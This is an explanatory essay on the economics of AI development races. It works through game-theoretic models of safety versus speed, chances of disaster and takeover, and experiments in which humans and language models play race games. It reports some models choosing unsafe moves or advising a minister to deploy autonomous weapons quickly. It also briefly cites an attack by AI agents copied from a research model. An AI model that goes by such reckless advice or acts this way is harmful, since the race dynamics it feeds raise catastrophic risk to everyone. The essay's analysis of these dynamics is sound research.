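A larger μ means that skill matters more compared with taking risks. If μ is 0.1, even the weakest team can overtake the strongest by cutting its safety by slightly more than 0.1. If μ is 10, giving up every precaution makes up for only a tenth of the largest possible gap in skill.

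A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards its rivals. A team with e = 0 is equally happy whoever wins safely, while a team with e = 1 regards a rival's safe win as no better than a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out values above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's safe win.

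Suppose no team knows how capable any of them is, itself included. They all face the same choice, so the model looks for a Nash equilibrium in which they all choose the same s. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε has two effects to weigh:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Its own win is worth s to it and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so taking the win from a rival gains it se. The expected gain is εse/μ.
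- It had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which gives

s = μ/(en),

or 1 if this comes to more than 1. Safety does not fall all the way to zero, because a less safe win is worth less.

With five teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, each team chooses a safety of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. Cutting safety gains the teams nothing, because they all cut it by the same amount and the most capable team still wins. Each team's expected payoff is 0.08, compared with 0.2 if all of them were fully safe. But a team that returned to full safety alone would win only about 3% of the time, and its expected payoff would fall to 0.03.

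### What the teams know about one another

If each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals', its choice in equilibrium is

s = x/(en − e + 1),

again with a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the most risks. A cut in safety does a team harm only if it wins, and a weak team rarely wins, so it has little to lose. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, each team's safety is half its capability. The more capable team always wins, and its capability is 4/3 on average, so its average safety is 2/3 and the chance of disaster is 1/3.

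If everyone knows everyone's capability, the outcome depends on the gap between the two best teams, Δ. To win, the second-best team has to choose a safety more than Δ below the leader's, so winning is worth less than s − Δ to it, where s is the leader's safety. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second-best team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as the leader's safety is no higher than

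s = Δ/e.

The leader chooses exactly that level, capped at 1. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. Close races are the most dangerous, which is a reason to doubt that rival AI systems of similar strength will keep one another in check.

The table gives the chance of disaster in several cases, from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
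|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 1 | 0% | 37% | 5% |

In every row, the race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this, because organizations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Today's companies publish their models' scores on common tests, which brings them closer to the case in which every team knows how capable all the teams are. However, a test score does not show how far a company is from building a system that could take over.

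The risk of disaster can be higher or lower when teams know everyone's capability than when they know only their own. It is much higher when capability matters a great deal. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 10, the risk is 1.3% if each team knows only its own capability and 9.7% if each also knows the other's. This is because teams that know only their own capability are likely to cause a disaster only if both are weak, while teams that know both are likely to cause one whenever they are close in capability.

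Secrecy is not an obvious remedy, though. Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can make rivals trust one another less. Gan also notes that in Fudenberg and Koh's model of a long race between firms, hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a safe pace.

Adding teams raises the risk when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and when every team knows all of them. But if each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the risk, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to beat many rivals than one. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Later models treat the number of firms in more detail. In one that Gan cites, splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

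Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, share discoveries and agree on common aims. They also suggest steering research towards kinds of AI where taking risks brings little advantage.

### Greed as a form of enmity

A team that counts only its own winnings has e = 1, because a rival's success and a disaster both leave it with nothing. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who succeeds, so it has no reason to cut safety while the others are fully safe. Greed therefore makes the race more dangerous in this model, but how much depends on what else a greedy person has to lose in a disaster.

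Suppose winning would bring someone W, and she already has L, which she keeps unless there is a disaster. On the model's scale, her enmity is

e = W/(W + L).

An investor with nothing at stake except the winnings has L = 0, so e = 1. A laboratory head who would gain $5 billion by winning and values her own life at $100 billion has an e of about 0.05. If μ is 1 and nobody knows any laboratory's capability, including their own, up to 21 laboratories run by people like her could race without cutting safety at all. This supports the argument that selfishness protects us, because these laboratory heads need only care about their own lives.

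If the laboratory head also cared about $100 trillion of harm to other people, L would be about a thousand times as large and e would fall further, to about 0.00005. Selfish developers therefore race partly because they ignore the harm to others.

Enmity can also be high without greed. A government that expects a rival's AI to destroy its country has an e close to 1, even if none of its ministers stands to make money. So does a laboratory that is certain its rival would use AI to set up a permanent dictatorship and considers that as bad as a disaster.

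The risk can stay high even when enmity is very low. In the last row of the table, where e is 0.05, the risk is 37% if each team knows only its own capability, and it falls only to 33% as e approaches zero. This is because a weak team wins only when its rivals are weaker still, and weaker rivals take fewer precautions. If the team became more careful, it would sometimes lose to a more reckless one, so even two well-meaning laboratories can race. If e is exactly zero, complete safety for everyone is also an equilibrium, but the teams have to trust one another to reach it.

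### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues call their model simple and list refinements such as uncertain capabilities and levels of enmity that vary between teams. Nobody has measured μ or e for real AI companies, so the percentages in the table are not estimates of the danger from AI.

In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, each team chooses its level of safety once, so a team that cuts safety does not provoke anyone. A real company could add precautions after a frightening accident, or slow down because a rival had. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can change speed at any time, and in some conditions they both pause. Being able to respond could also make things worse. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might reach the dangerous equilibrium gradually, each answering the others' small cuts with one of its own. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues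 that racing is not even in an actor's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race.

In the model, safety work always slows a team down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an economic model of the race to artificial general intelligence, makes a similar assumption and calls the slowdown an "alignment tax". But some safety work, such as training a system to follow instructions, also makes the product better. If teams could reach a safety level of 0.6 without losing speed, the five teams that chose 0.4 would choose 0.6 instead, and the risk would fall from 60% to 40%. Teams would then keep the safety work that customers notice because it is profitable, but the race would still lead them to cut back on the rest.

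This argument assumes that only the first team to finish wins anything. In an ordinary market, the company that comes second can still make good profits, so companies have less reason to hurry. *Against racing to AGI* also suggests that people overestimate what the winner would gain. However, the assumption is more reasonable if the leader can use its AI to build the next system faster, because a short lead could then become permanent.

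In the model, the chance of disaster depends only on the winner's safety. This understates the danger if the losers later release their own systems. If two teams each have a safety of 0.9, the chance of disaster is 10% when only the winner's system matters, but 19% when both release systems that fail independently. The model overstates the danger if rivals could stop the winner's system from doing harm. Of the three factors that make up the chance of a takeover, it covers deployment but not opportunity or failed response.

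In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a disaster hurts every team equally, whichever team causes it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* explains why this might not make anyone more careful. Investors usually wait when a mistake would be expensive and irreversible. But if a rival would run the same risk in a developer's place, the developer faces the same possible loss whether it goes first or not, so the loss gives it no reason to wait. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the possible loss still gives a team some reason to be careful, because the team can make its own win safer than a rival's.

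### People playing the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a different race for money. They paired participants recruited online and asked each person to act for a company competing for technological supremacy. Of the 471 people recruited, 340 completed the experiment, and most of the others ran out of time.

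As in the race game described earlier, a safe move took a player forward 1 step and an unsafe move 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

In each round, two safe players also got 1 point each, and two unsafe players got 2 each. If only one was unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the safe player got 0.6.

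The winner risked a setback that wiped out all its points from the race. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and the winner's actual chance was that maximum multiplied by the share of its moves that were unsafe. If the maximum was 60%, a winner who had made half its moves unsafe had a 30% chance of a setback. The loser kept its points from the rounds.

The table shows what players could expect to earn if they made the same kind of move throughout, and how often people chose the unsafe move after the first round.

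| Maximum risk | Both always safe (points each) | Both always unsafe (points each) | Unsafe player against a safe one (points) | Safe player against an unsafe one (points) | Unsafe moves people made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 56.4% |

If each player had to make either only safe moves or only faster, unsafe ones, hurrying would earn more on average at a maximum risk of 10%, whatever the other player did. At 60% and 90%, it would earn more only if the other player hurried too, so trust would be enough to keep both careful. Yet even at 90%, people chose unsafe moves more than half the time, although two players who always hurried could expect to earn about a ninth as much as two careful players.

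One explanation is that players could mix safe and unsafe moves. Against someone who always plays safe, a player can win the whole prize instead of half by making a single unsafe move. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that move carries only a 10% chance of a setback. So complete safety is hard to sustain even when always playing unsafe is clearly foolish.

The odds that a player would choose the unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round, after allowing for the player's own last move and position in the race. Before the race, participants also chose between gambles of varying risk. Those choices did not predict how recklessly they raced, which suggests that the situation mattered more than a general taste for risk.

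The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. Fernández Domingos and Han report that players who were behind chose the unsafe move more often than players who were ahead. In their most detailed analysis, this pattern is clear only when both players had just played safe. In that case, each extra step behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third. This result is only just statistically significant, and it is not significant when the analysis excludes each player's opening move. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimated effect reverses, with players further ahead more likely to be unsafe again.

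The researchers also had not planned these analyses. They had planned to compare maximum risks of 60% and 90%, and found no difference. They added the 10% group later, and it included a much larger share of South Africans than the 60% group. Once they adjusted for participants' backgrounds, the differences between the risk levels were no longer statistically significant.

Because every participant had a rival, the experiment shows how people behave in a race but not whether the race made them less careful. Testing that would require a comparison group that faced the same risks without a rival.

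The risk also fell only on the person who took it, whereas a takeover would harm the loser of the race and everyone who never took part. A shared risk might make people more careful, because they would not want to hurt others, or less careful, because coming second would no longer protect them.

### Language models playing the same race

In August 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse* compared seven AI models with the human players over the first five rounds of this game. The models played mostly against copies of themselves. Humans chose unsafe moves 56% of the time. The figure was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for three Google Gemini models.

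Some models responded to the risk far more than people did. Claude Opus 5 chose the unsafe move almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Gemini 3 Flash chose it 100% of the time at the lower level and 54% of the time at the higher one. GPT-5-nano was cautious throughout.

The models' behaviour also depended heavily on their instructions. The researchers described each company's executive in six ways, from very cautious to very fond of risk. Switching from the most cautious description to the least cautious raised the rate of unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. An owner could probably make an agent reckless just by instructing it to be, so an AI system that obeys its owner may still make a race more dangerous.

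The figures do not show how such agents would run a real company, partly because the agents may not have understood the game. When the researchers tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race correctly only 37% of the time and expected payoffs only 17% of the time. When the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, the story around the game changed the model's choices only when P meant "safe".

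Adding competitors had no consistent effect on how often the models made unsafe moves. GPT-5-nano's moves were unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano's rate stayed between 84% and 87%. Adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions, so these results are weak evidence about whether more competition makes AI agents less careful.

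### When AI models give advice about a race

Developers and governments may also ask AI models whether to race. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on high-stakes choices between two parties. Its revised version has 1,535 scenarios. In one scenario from the original version, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or deploy them quickly, while a rival country makes the same choice. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast advised the minister to deploy them quickly, while Claude Opus 4.5 advised a limit.

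Each model advised both sides. In scenarios with the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, like this one, the models told both sides to cooperate only 47% of the time on average. The models differed widely. In the original version, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the action that was best for both sides together 93% of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so 2% of the time.

The models gave more cautious advice in scenarios based on Chicken, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but a crash is the worst outcome for both. The models advised both sides to hold back 77% of the time. Whether a model recommends racing to build AI may therefore depend on whether it treats a race as merely leaving both developers worse off or as leading them to disaster.

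The models gave more selfish advice when the payoffs were more explicit. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the stories, the models chose the jointly best action about 11 percentage points less often in these two games. When the researchers removed the stories and left only the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, the models chose the self-interested action about 91% of the time. In four models' written reasoning, trying to get the highest payoff was associated with worse joint outcomes, and concern for everyone's welfare with better ones.

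These were single decisions between two equal parties, with no chance to build a reputation or punish a broken promise. The models also gave advice rather than acting. When different models advised the two sides, the share of good joint outcomes was about 6 percentage points lower on average.

Cobben and colleagues then tested changes to the scenarios that might help. A trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side raised the share of jointly best choices by 31 percentage points. But promises could backfire in Chicken, because models told that the other side would swerve often advised driving straight on. Crashes rose from 6% to 26% when the sides could exchange messages, and to 38% when they could make commitments. A developer that promises to be careful might likewise encourage a rival to hurry, unless the promise also binds the rival.

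## When shared danger makes self-interested rivals slow down

A developer may slow down without a binding promise if it expects its rival to follow. Purely selfish firms sometimes stop when they can watch and respond to one another, provided the danger is large enough and they trust each other enough. The teams in the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues could not watch and respond to one another in this way.

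### How a larger shared loss changes the game

Suppose two firms can each race or stop, with the same payoffs as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma: 3 each if both stop, 2 each if both race, and 4 for a firm that races alone, which leaves the other with 1. Now suppose that any racing, by one firm or both, brings a 10% chance of a disaster that hurts both equally. If the disaster would cost each firm 4, its expected cost is 0.4, and a firm's payoffs are:

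| | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm stops | 3 | 0.6 |
| Firm races | 3.6 | 1.6 |

The firm does better by racing in both columns, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. If the disaster would cost each firm 20, its expected cost is 2:

| | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm stops | 3 | −1 |
| Firm races | 2 | 0 |

Now the firm does better to match its rival, whether the rival stops or races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. Both firms are better off if both stop, but with these numbers a firm should stop only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to stop too.

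In the right-hand column, a larger loss lowers both rows by the same amount, so it never changes how they compare. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* uses this reasoning to argue that a shared disaster deters nobody. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) likewise argues that racing remains the only equilibrium even when firms take catastrophic risk into account, partly because they see falling behind as certain and immediate, and disaster as possible and distant.

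But in the left-hand column, the firm can prevent the disaster by stopping, so the whole loss counts against racing. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether one firm's restraint can affect what the other does. *Against racing to AGI* takes no position on whether to race against an opponent who is certain to race regardless, but argues that no real opponent is certain to do so.

That paper's own payoff table is less favourable to restraint than it seems. If the opponent holds back, an actor gets 3 whether or not it races, so racing no longer has an advantage. But if the opponent races, the actor gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so racing is never the worse choice. The payoff for racing alone would have to fall below 3 to make this a stag hunt.

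With even more danger, a firm would stop no matter what its rival did. In the example with a loss of 20, suppose a second racing firm raises the chance of disaster from 10% to 20%. If both firms raced, each would get −2, while a firm that stopped as its rival raced on would get −1. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* finds a similar progression for two states, from a forced race to a problem of trust and then to a mutual pause.

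Fernández Domingos and Han had people play a race game in which only the winner risks a setback. The game creates a dilemma only if there is enough danger. Suppose each player must make either only safe moves or only unsafe ones. If the maximum risk of a setback is below about 13%, two unsafe players earn more than two safe ones, so racing leaves neither worse off. The payoffs imply a prisoner's dilemma between about 13% and 51%, and a stag hunt between about 51% and 92%. Above that, safe play is best whatever the other player does.

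### When going further stops being worthwhile

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that improve their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. Better technology raises a firm's own profit and lowers its rival's. The danger depends on the more advanced firm's technology, and it ends when both firms have stopped.

A firm deciding whether to continue development compares the percentage gain in profit with the hazard rate. If another month would raise all its future profits by 3% and carry a 2% chance of ending them, it continues. If the chance were 4%, it would rather stop, as long as its rival stopped too.

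In one of their examples, the two firms compete for shares of a market that grows as technology improves. The table shows the results of their formulas for one set of their illustrative parameters. The technology starts at 0 and improves by 1 per unit of time.

| Situation | Technology level at the end | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| One firm has the whole market, or two firms maximize their joint profit | 1.0 | 22% |
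| One firm develops while its rival stays at 0 | 1.9 | 44% |
| Two firms continue to the latest point at which both would stop | 3.5 | 78% |

Greed alone produces a 22% chance of disaster in this example, and competition for customers produces the rest. Fudenberg and Koh's monopolist is the firm in the middle row, which still gains market share by improving. They prove that two rational firms that observe each other perfectly always end up between the middle and bottom rows. In the equilibrium they calculate for these parameters, both firms go all the way to 3.5.

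### How one firm's stop leads the other to stop

Suppose both firms have reached 3.5, where the gain from going further no longer exceeds the hazard rate. If one stops, the other sees it at once and could pull ahead of a rival that will never improve again. Even this, the best opportunity it could hope for, is not worth the danger, so it stops too.

The firm that stopped could predict that its rival would stop too. Carrying on would have been no better for it than pulling ahead of a stationary rival, which was already not worth the risk. So neither firm goes past 3.5, even though they have no agreement and each cares only about itself.

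At a level of 3, the same reasoning fails. If one firm stopped there, its rival would continue, because the extra customers would still be worth the danger. Competition therefore takes the firms far past 1.0, where they would have stopped if they had maximized their joint profit. In some cases, one firm stops early and the other continues for a while, but both stop before the latest point.

### Slow news and distrust

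Firms may not learn immediately that a rival has stopped. In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the technology is already so dangerous that both firms should stop at once. If a unit of time is a year, disaster arrives after one year of racing on average. A firm's prospects are worth:

- 10 years of its current profit if both firms stop now
- 1.18 years if both race until disaster
- 0.74 years if it stops and its rival never does.

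If each firm knows that the other is rational, being slow to notice that a rival has stopped does little harm here. Racing forever is an equilibrium only if firms take more than 15 years on average to notice. If they notice sooner than that, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, though each would like the other to stop first and they may delay a little.

Distrust does much more damage. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm might never stop, and that its rival cannot tell whether it will. The table shows what happens in the example if firms take two years on average to notice that a rival has stopped.

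| Chance that a rival is willing to stop | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium |
| 9% to 17% | Willing firms may all stop at once, or both may race until disaster |
| Above 17% | Two willing firms are less likely to race until disaster, and the limit on that chance falls as trust rises |

If each rival has a 50% chance of being willing, the chance that two willing firms race forever is at most about 4%. Between 9% and 17%, neither firm would stop first, but both would stop on a set date if each expected the other to do the same. A public deadline might therefore help even if nobody could enforce it.

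These thresholds are low because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing. If the hazard rate were 0.6 a year instead of 1, the same formulas would give a threshold of a 38% chance that the rival was willing. Below that chance, racing would be the only equilibrium, even though both firms would still gain a great deal by stopping together.

Better detection can make matters worse before it helps. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8% chance its rival is willing to stop.

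| Average time to notice a stop | Result |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 years | Stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria |
| 7 months to 2.3 years | Racing forever is the only equilibrium |
| Less than 7 months | A willing firm has reason to stop first if its rival is likely enough to wait |

Suppose both firms plan to stop today. Either could instead keep racing until it sees proof that the other has stopped. If proof takes years, waiting is very dangerous because the firm keeps racing in the meantime. If proof arrives sooner, waiting is less dangerous and protects the firm from being left behind by a rival that never stops. But if both firms wait for proof, neither stops, because neither ever sees the other stop.

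Once detection is fast enough, a firm can risk stopping first, because a willing rival will soon notice and follow. But even instant detection would only lower the upper bound on the chance that two willing firms race forever to about 30% at this level of trust.

### Keeping pace with safety research

In *Racing to Ruin*, firms that stop can never restart, and safety research never makes the technology less dangerous. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same two economists, changes both assumptions. Each firm can choose any speed up to a maximum and change it at any time. Safety research raises a safety threshold at a steady but slower speed. The technology poses no danger while the leading firm's capability is at or below the threshold. If the capability is above the threshold, the danger continues, even during a pause, until safety research catches up.

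Pacing means developing AI no faster than safety work can keep up, so firms that pace in this model advance along the threshold. The table shows one of the paper's numerical examples as yearly rates, with one unit of time treated as 30 years.

| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in a firm's profit from its own racing | α | 6.7% a year |
| Fall in its profit from its rival's racing | β | 3.3% a year |
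| Rate at which it discounts future profit | r | 10% a year |
| Speed of safety research compared with racing | g | one half |
| Effective hazard of racing | λeff | 3% a year |

The danger rises as racing firms move further above the threshold. The effective hazard is the constant rate of danger that would make racing from the threshold worth as much to them as it is under the rising danger.

If both firms race, each one's profit grows by α − β, or 3.3% a year. If both pace, it grows half as fast. Pacing therefore costs them 1.7 percentage points of growth a year and spares them an effective hazard of 3%. In general, joint pacing pays at least as much as joint racing when

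λeff ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

In the example, pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)), or 12 years of current profit. Racing is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λeff), or 10.3 years.

This comparison shows which outcome the firms would prefer if they could choose together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* examines two strategies to find out what each firm would choose on its own. One is to race at full speed forever. In the other, firms that are level at the threshold pace together, a firm that falls behind races to catch up, and the leader chooses when to wait for it.

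| Effective hazard | In the example | Which strategy is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 1.7% a year | Only racing |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | 1.7% to 3.3% a year | Both |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 3.3% a year | Only pacing |

The lower boundary matches the condition for both firms to do better by pacing than by both racing. This is because a firm that starts level with its rival at the threshold can always race, and racing leaves it at least as well off as if both had raced, whatever its rival does. It would therefore abandon pacing if it would do better with both firms racing.

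The upper boundary is higher because a firm that slows down alone gives up its own growth while its rival's growth continues to hurt it. At an effective hazard of 3%, this keeps the firms racing if each expects the other to race. In the paper's example, a firm has a small lead over a rival that always races. The leader would get 10.2 years of profit by slowing until the rival caught up and 10.3 by racing immediately, so it races, although two level firms could each have had 12 by pacing.

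Below the lower boundary, both firms prefer joint racing to joint pacing, so they are not trapped. But the model counts only the profit they would lose in a disaster. A constant hazard of 1.5% a year adds up to about a 14% chance of disaster over ten years, which people outside the firms might find intolerable. Neither firm would want an agreement to slow down, so these people could not rely on one for protection.

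Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms give up less growth by waiting for it. With a constant hazard of 1% a year above the threshold, racing is the only equilibrium if safety research moves at half of racing speed. At 80%, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and at 90%, only pacing is.

Firms might still refuse to wait if safety research had already fallen far behind. With a constant hazard of 3% a year and the other numbers from the example, two evenly matched firms would race rather than pause unless safety research could catch up within about 3.7 years.

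The threat of a race can also help keep firms from racing. Both firms could go slowly until one of them sped up, and then race forever. The threat is believable when racing is itself an equilibrium, because each firm would then want to race if the other did.

### Models that rivals cannot see

AI companies often use a model internally before they release it, so *Cooperating against Catastrophe* considers what happens if a firm's progress stays hidden for a fixed period before release. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead during that time, and it keeps the lead even if its rival starts racing once the new model appears.

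The paper's formulas give the longest period of secrecy at which pacing can last, given the example's numbers and a constant hazard above the threshold.

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest period of secrecy |
|---|---|
| 1.7% a year | 3 months |
| 2% a year | 2.6 years |
| 3% a year | 18 years |
| 3.4% a year | No limit |

Secrecy is therefore most harmful when pacing is only slightly better for the firms than racing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) reaches a related conclusion, that mutual restraint between countries lasts only while each still has time to respond to a rival's secret advance.

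*Cooperating against Catastrophe* concludes that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator track it. This is good advice for firms that know their rivals are rational. But if firms deeply distrust each other, the results of *Racing to Ruin* suggest that getting information somewhat faster could encourage each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

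The model also assumes that hidden AI systems pose no danger before release. The Hugging Face attack is a strong reason to doubt this, since most of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI was testing.

### What the results depend on

Fudenberg and Koh use two firms in both of their models. They say the argument in *Racing to Ruin* for stopping at a definite point extends to more firms if everyone observes every stop immediately. But a large group is much harder to trust. If ten rivals are each 90% likely to be willing to stop, independently of one another, the chance that all ten are willing is only 35%.

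The firms also stop because a disaster would end all their profits. Suppose going further would raise a firm's profit by 2% but bring a 3% chance of disaster. If the disaster would take all of the firm's profit, the expected loss is about 3%, so the firm should stop once its rival does. If it would take only half, the expected loss is about 1.5%, and the firm should continue.

Stopping has to reduce the danger too. Fudenberg and Koh briefly consider a permanent risk that remains after development ends. A firm then stops only if the proportional gain in its profit is no greater than

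(increase in the yearly risk)/(discount rate + current yearly risk).

Suppose a firm discounts future profit at 10% a year, and one more step would permanently add 1 percentage point to the annual risk of takeover. If that risk is already 5%, the firm takes the step only if it would raise profit by more than 6.7%. If the risk is already 40%, any gain above 2% is enough, because the firm has little expected future profit left to lose. High danger could therefore make selfish firms more reckless if they could no longer escape it.

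### What one optimist does

In both models, the firms know how the danger depends on their technology, but real developers disagree about whether there is any danger. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI, yet 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about such risks.

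Suppose one of the two firms in the stag hunt sees no danger. It believes it would get 4 by racing alone and 3 by stopping, so it races. The other firm understands the danger, but against a racing rival it gets 0 by racing and −1 by stopping, so it races too. Because one firm was wrong about the danger, both end up with an expected payoff of 0 instead of 3.

Even a mild optimist can have this effect. In the yearly example of pacing, suppose one firm thinks the effective hazard is 3% and the other thinks it is 1%. Their average estimate of 2% is high enough to make pacing worthwhile. But the optimist's estimate is below 1.7%, so it prefers to race. The other firm's estimate is below 3.3%, so its best response to a rival that always races is to race too.

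An optimist might also accept that AI is dangerous but think that making it safe takes little investment. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) includes this view in a race model by letting players disagree about how much safety a given investment produces. An optimistic player expects to need less investment to reach the same level of risk, and so may be much less safe than it believes.

Two firms that both see the danger can still race if each suspects that the other doesn't. A firm that sees no danger behaves like the type in *Racing to Ruin* that never stops. In the example with a hazard rate of 0.6 a year, two firms that both see the danger would race until disaster if each thought there was only a 30% chance that the other saw it.

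## How the number of firms and the size of the prize change the risk

If all developers were equally greedy, it is unclear whether one, two or ten would be safest. A lone developer has nobody to race. With ten developers instead of two, each has more rivals but a smaller chance of winning, so it may gain less from a little extra haste. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, the answer depended on what the teams knew about one another. Later models suggest that a lone developer would hurry least, but their results differ on whether ten developers are worse than two.

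### Dividing resources between speed and safety

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending more on speed raises a firm's chance of building artificial general intelligence first, while spending more on safety lowers the chance of an existential catastrophe but delays the firm.

If more firms share the same total resources, they put more of those resources into speed. AI then arrives sooner and is more dangerous. This is probably because a firm hurries in order to win instead of a rival. A lone developer is certain to be first, so it has no rival to beat. With two equal firms, each faces a 50% chance that its rival wins, and with ten, each faces a combined 90% chance that one of its rivals does.

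A hypothetical example shows why firms race when the market is above a critical size, even though success has negative expected value for them. Suppose that building the AI brings a 30% chance of a disaster that would cost each of two firms $100 billion, whichever of them builds it. If there is no disaster, the winner gains $40 billion.

| Who builds the AI | Expected result for a firm |
|---|---|
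| Nobody | 0 |
| The firm itself | −$2 billion |
| Its rival | −$30 billion |

Even the winner would be better off if nobody built it. But a firm expects to lose $30 billion if it drops out while its rival carries on, and only $16 billion if it stays in with an even chance of winning. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the economists, gives the same explanation to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's school of public policy. As in the stag hunt, this explanation holds only if the rival would carry on alone.

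The model could also explain why some executives warn about AI and call for regulation while investing billions in building it. A selfish firm can sincerely want a rule that binds both itself and its rivals, like the managers who would support a ban but not act first. Firms can therefore have selfish reasons to support regulation other than keeping out competitors, the motive Andreessen suspects.

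Giving each firm more resources always makes the AI arrive sooner, but whether it makes the AI more or less dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical market size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety where there are few firms, because each can then work on both speed and safety. A general restriction on computing power could therefore make AI less safe in such a market. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

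### Why two rivals might be more dangerous than ten

Mattias Polborn, the third of these economists, had earlier reached a different result on his own in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In his model, each developer decides how much freedom to give its AI. More freedom makes the AI stronger, but freedom beyond some limit that nobody knows in advance causes a catastrophe for every developer.

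The danger depends only on the AI with the most freedom. A developer that is more careful than its most reckless rival therefore makes its own AI weaker without making anybody safer. In equilibrium, all developers take the same risk, and the one that places the highest value on winning sets the level of that risk.

The table shows the results of Polborn's formula when a catastrophe is ten times as bad for a developer as winning is good. An AI that is 10% stronger than a rival's has 1.3 times the rival's chance of winning where strength matters less, and 17 times where it matters more.

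| Number of developers | Chance of catastrophe if strength matters less | Chance of catastrophe if strength matters more |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

Having more rivals doesn't change how much a developer loses in a catastrophe, but it makes a slightly stronger AI less likely to decide who wins, so developers gain less from recklessness. These figures are for the safest equilibrium. There is always another equilibrium in which everyone is as reckless as possible.

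A lone developer would take no risk here, because it would win with even the weakest AI. This result is too optimistic about monopolies, since a real monopolist can charge more for a better product. In the earlier example, Fudenberg and Koh's monopolist accepted a 22% chance of disaster.

The newcomers also have to be no more reckless than the existing developers. Suppose two developers each fear a catastrophe ten times as much as they want to win, and eight more join them, one of which fears it only twice as much as it wants to win. Where strength matters less, the chance of catastrophe rises from 6.7% to 11.4%. A larger group is more likely to include such a developer, which is a good reason not to rely on having many developers for safety.

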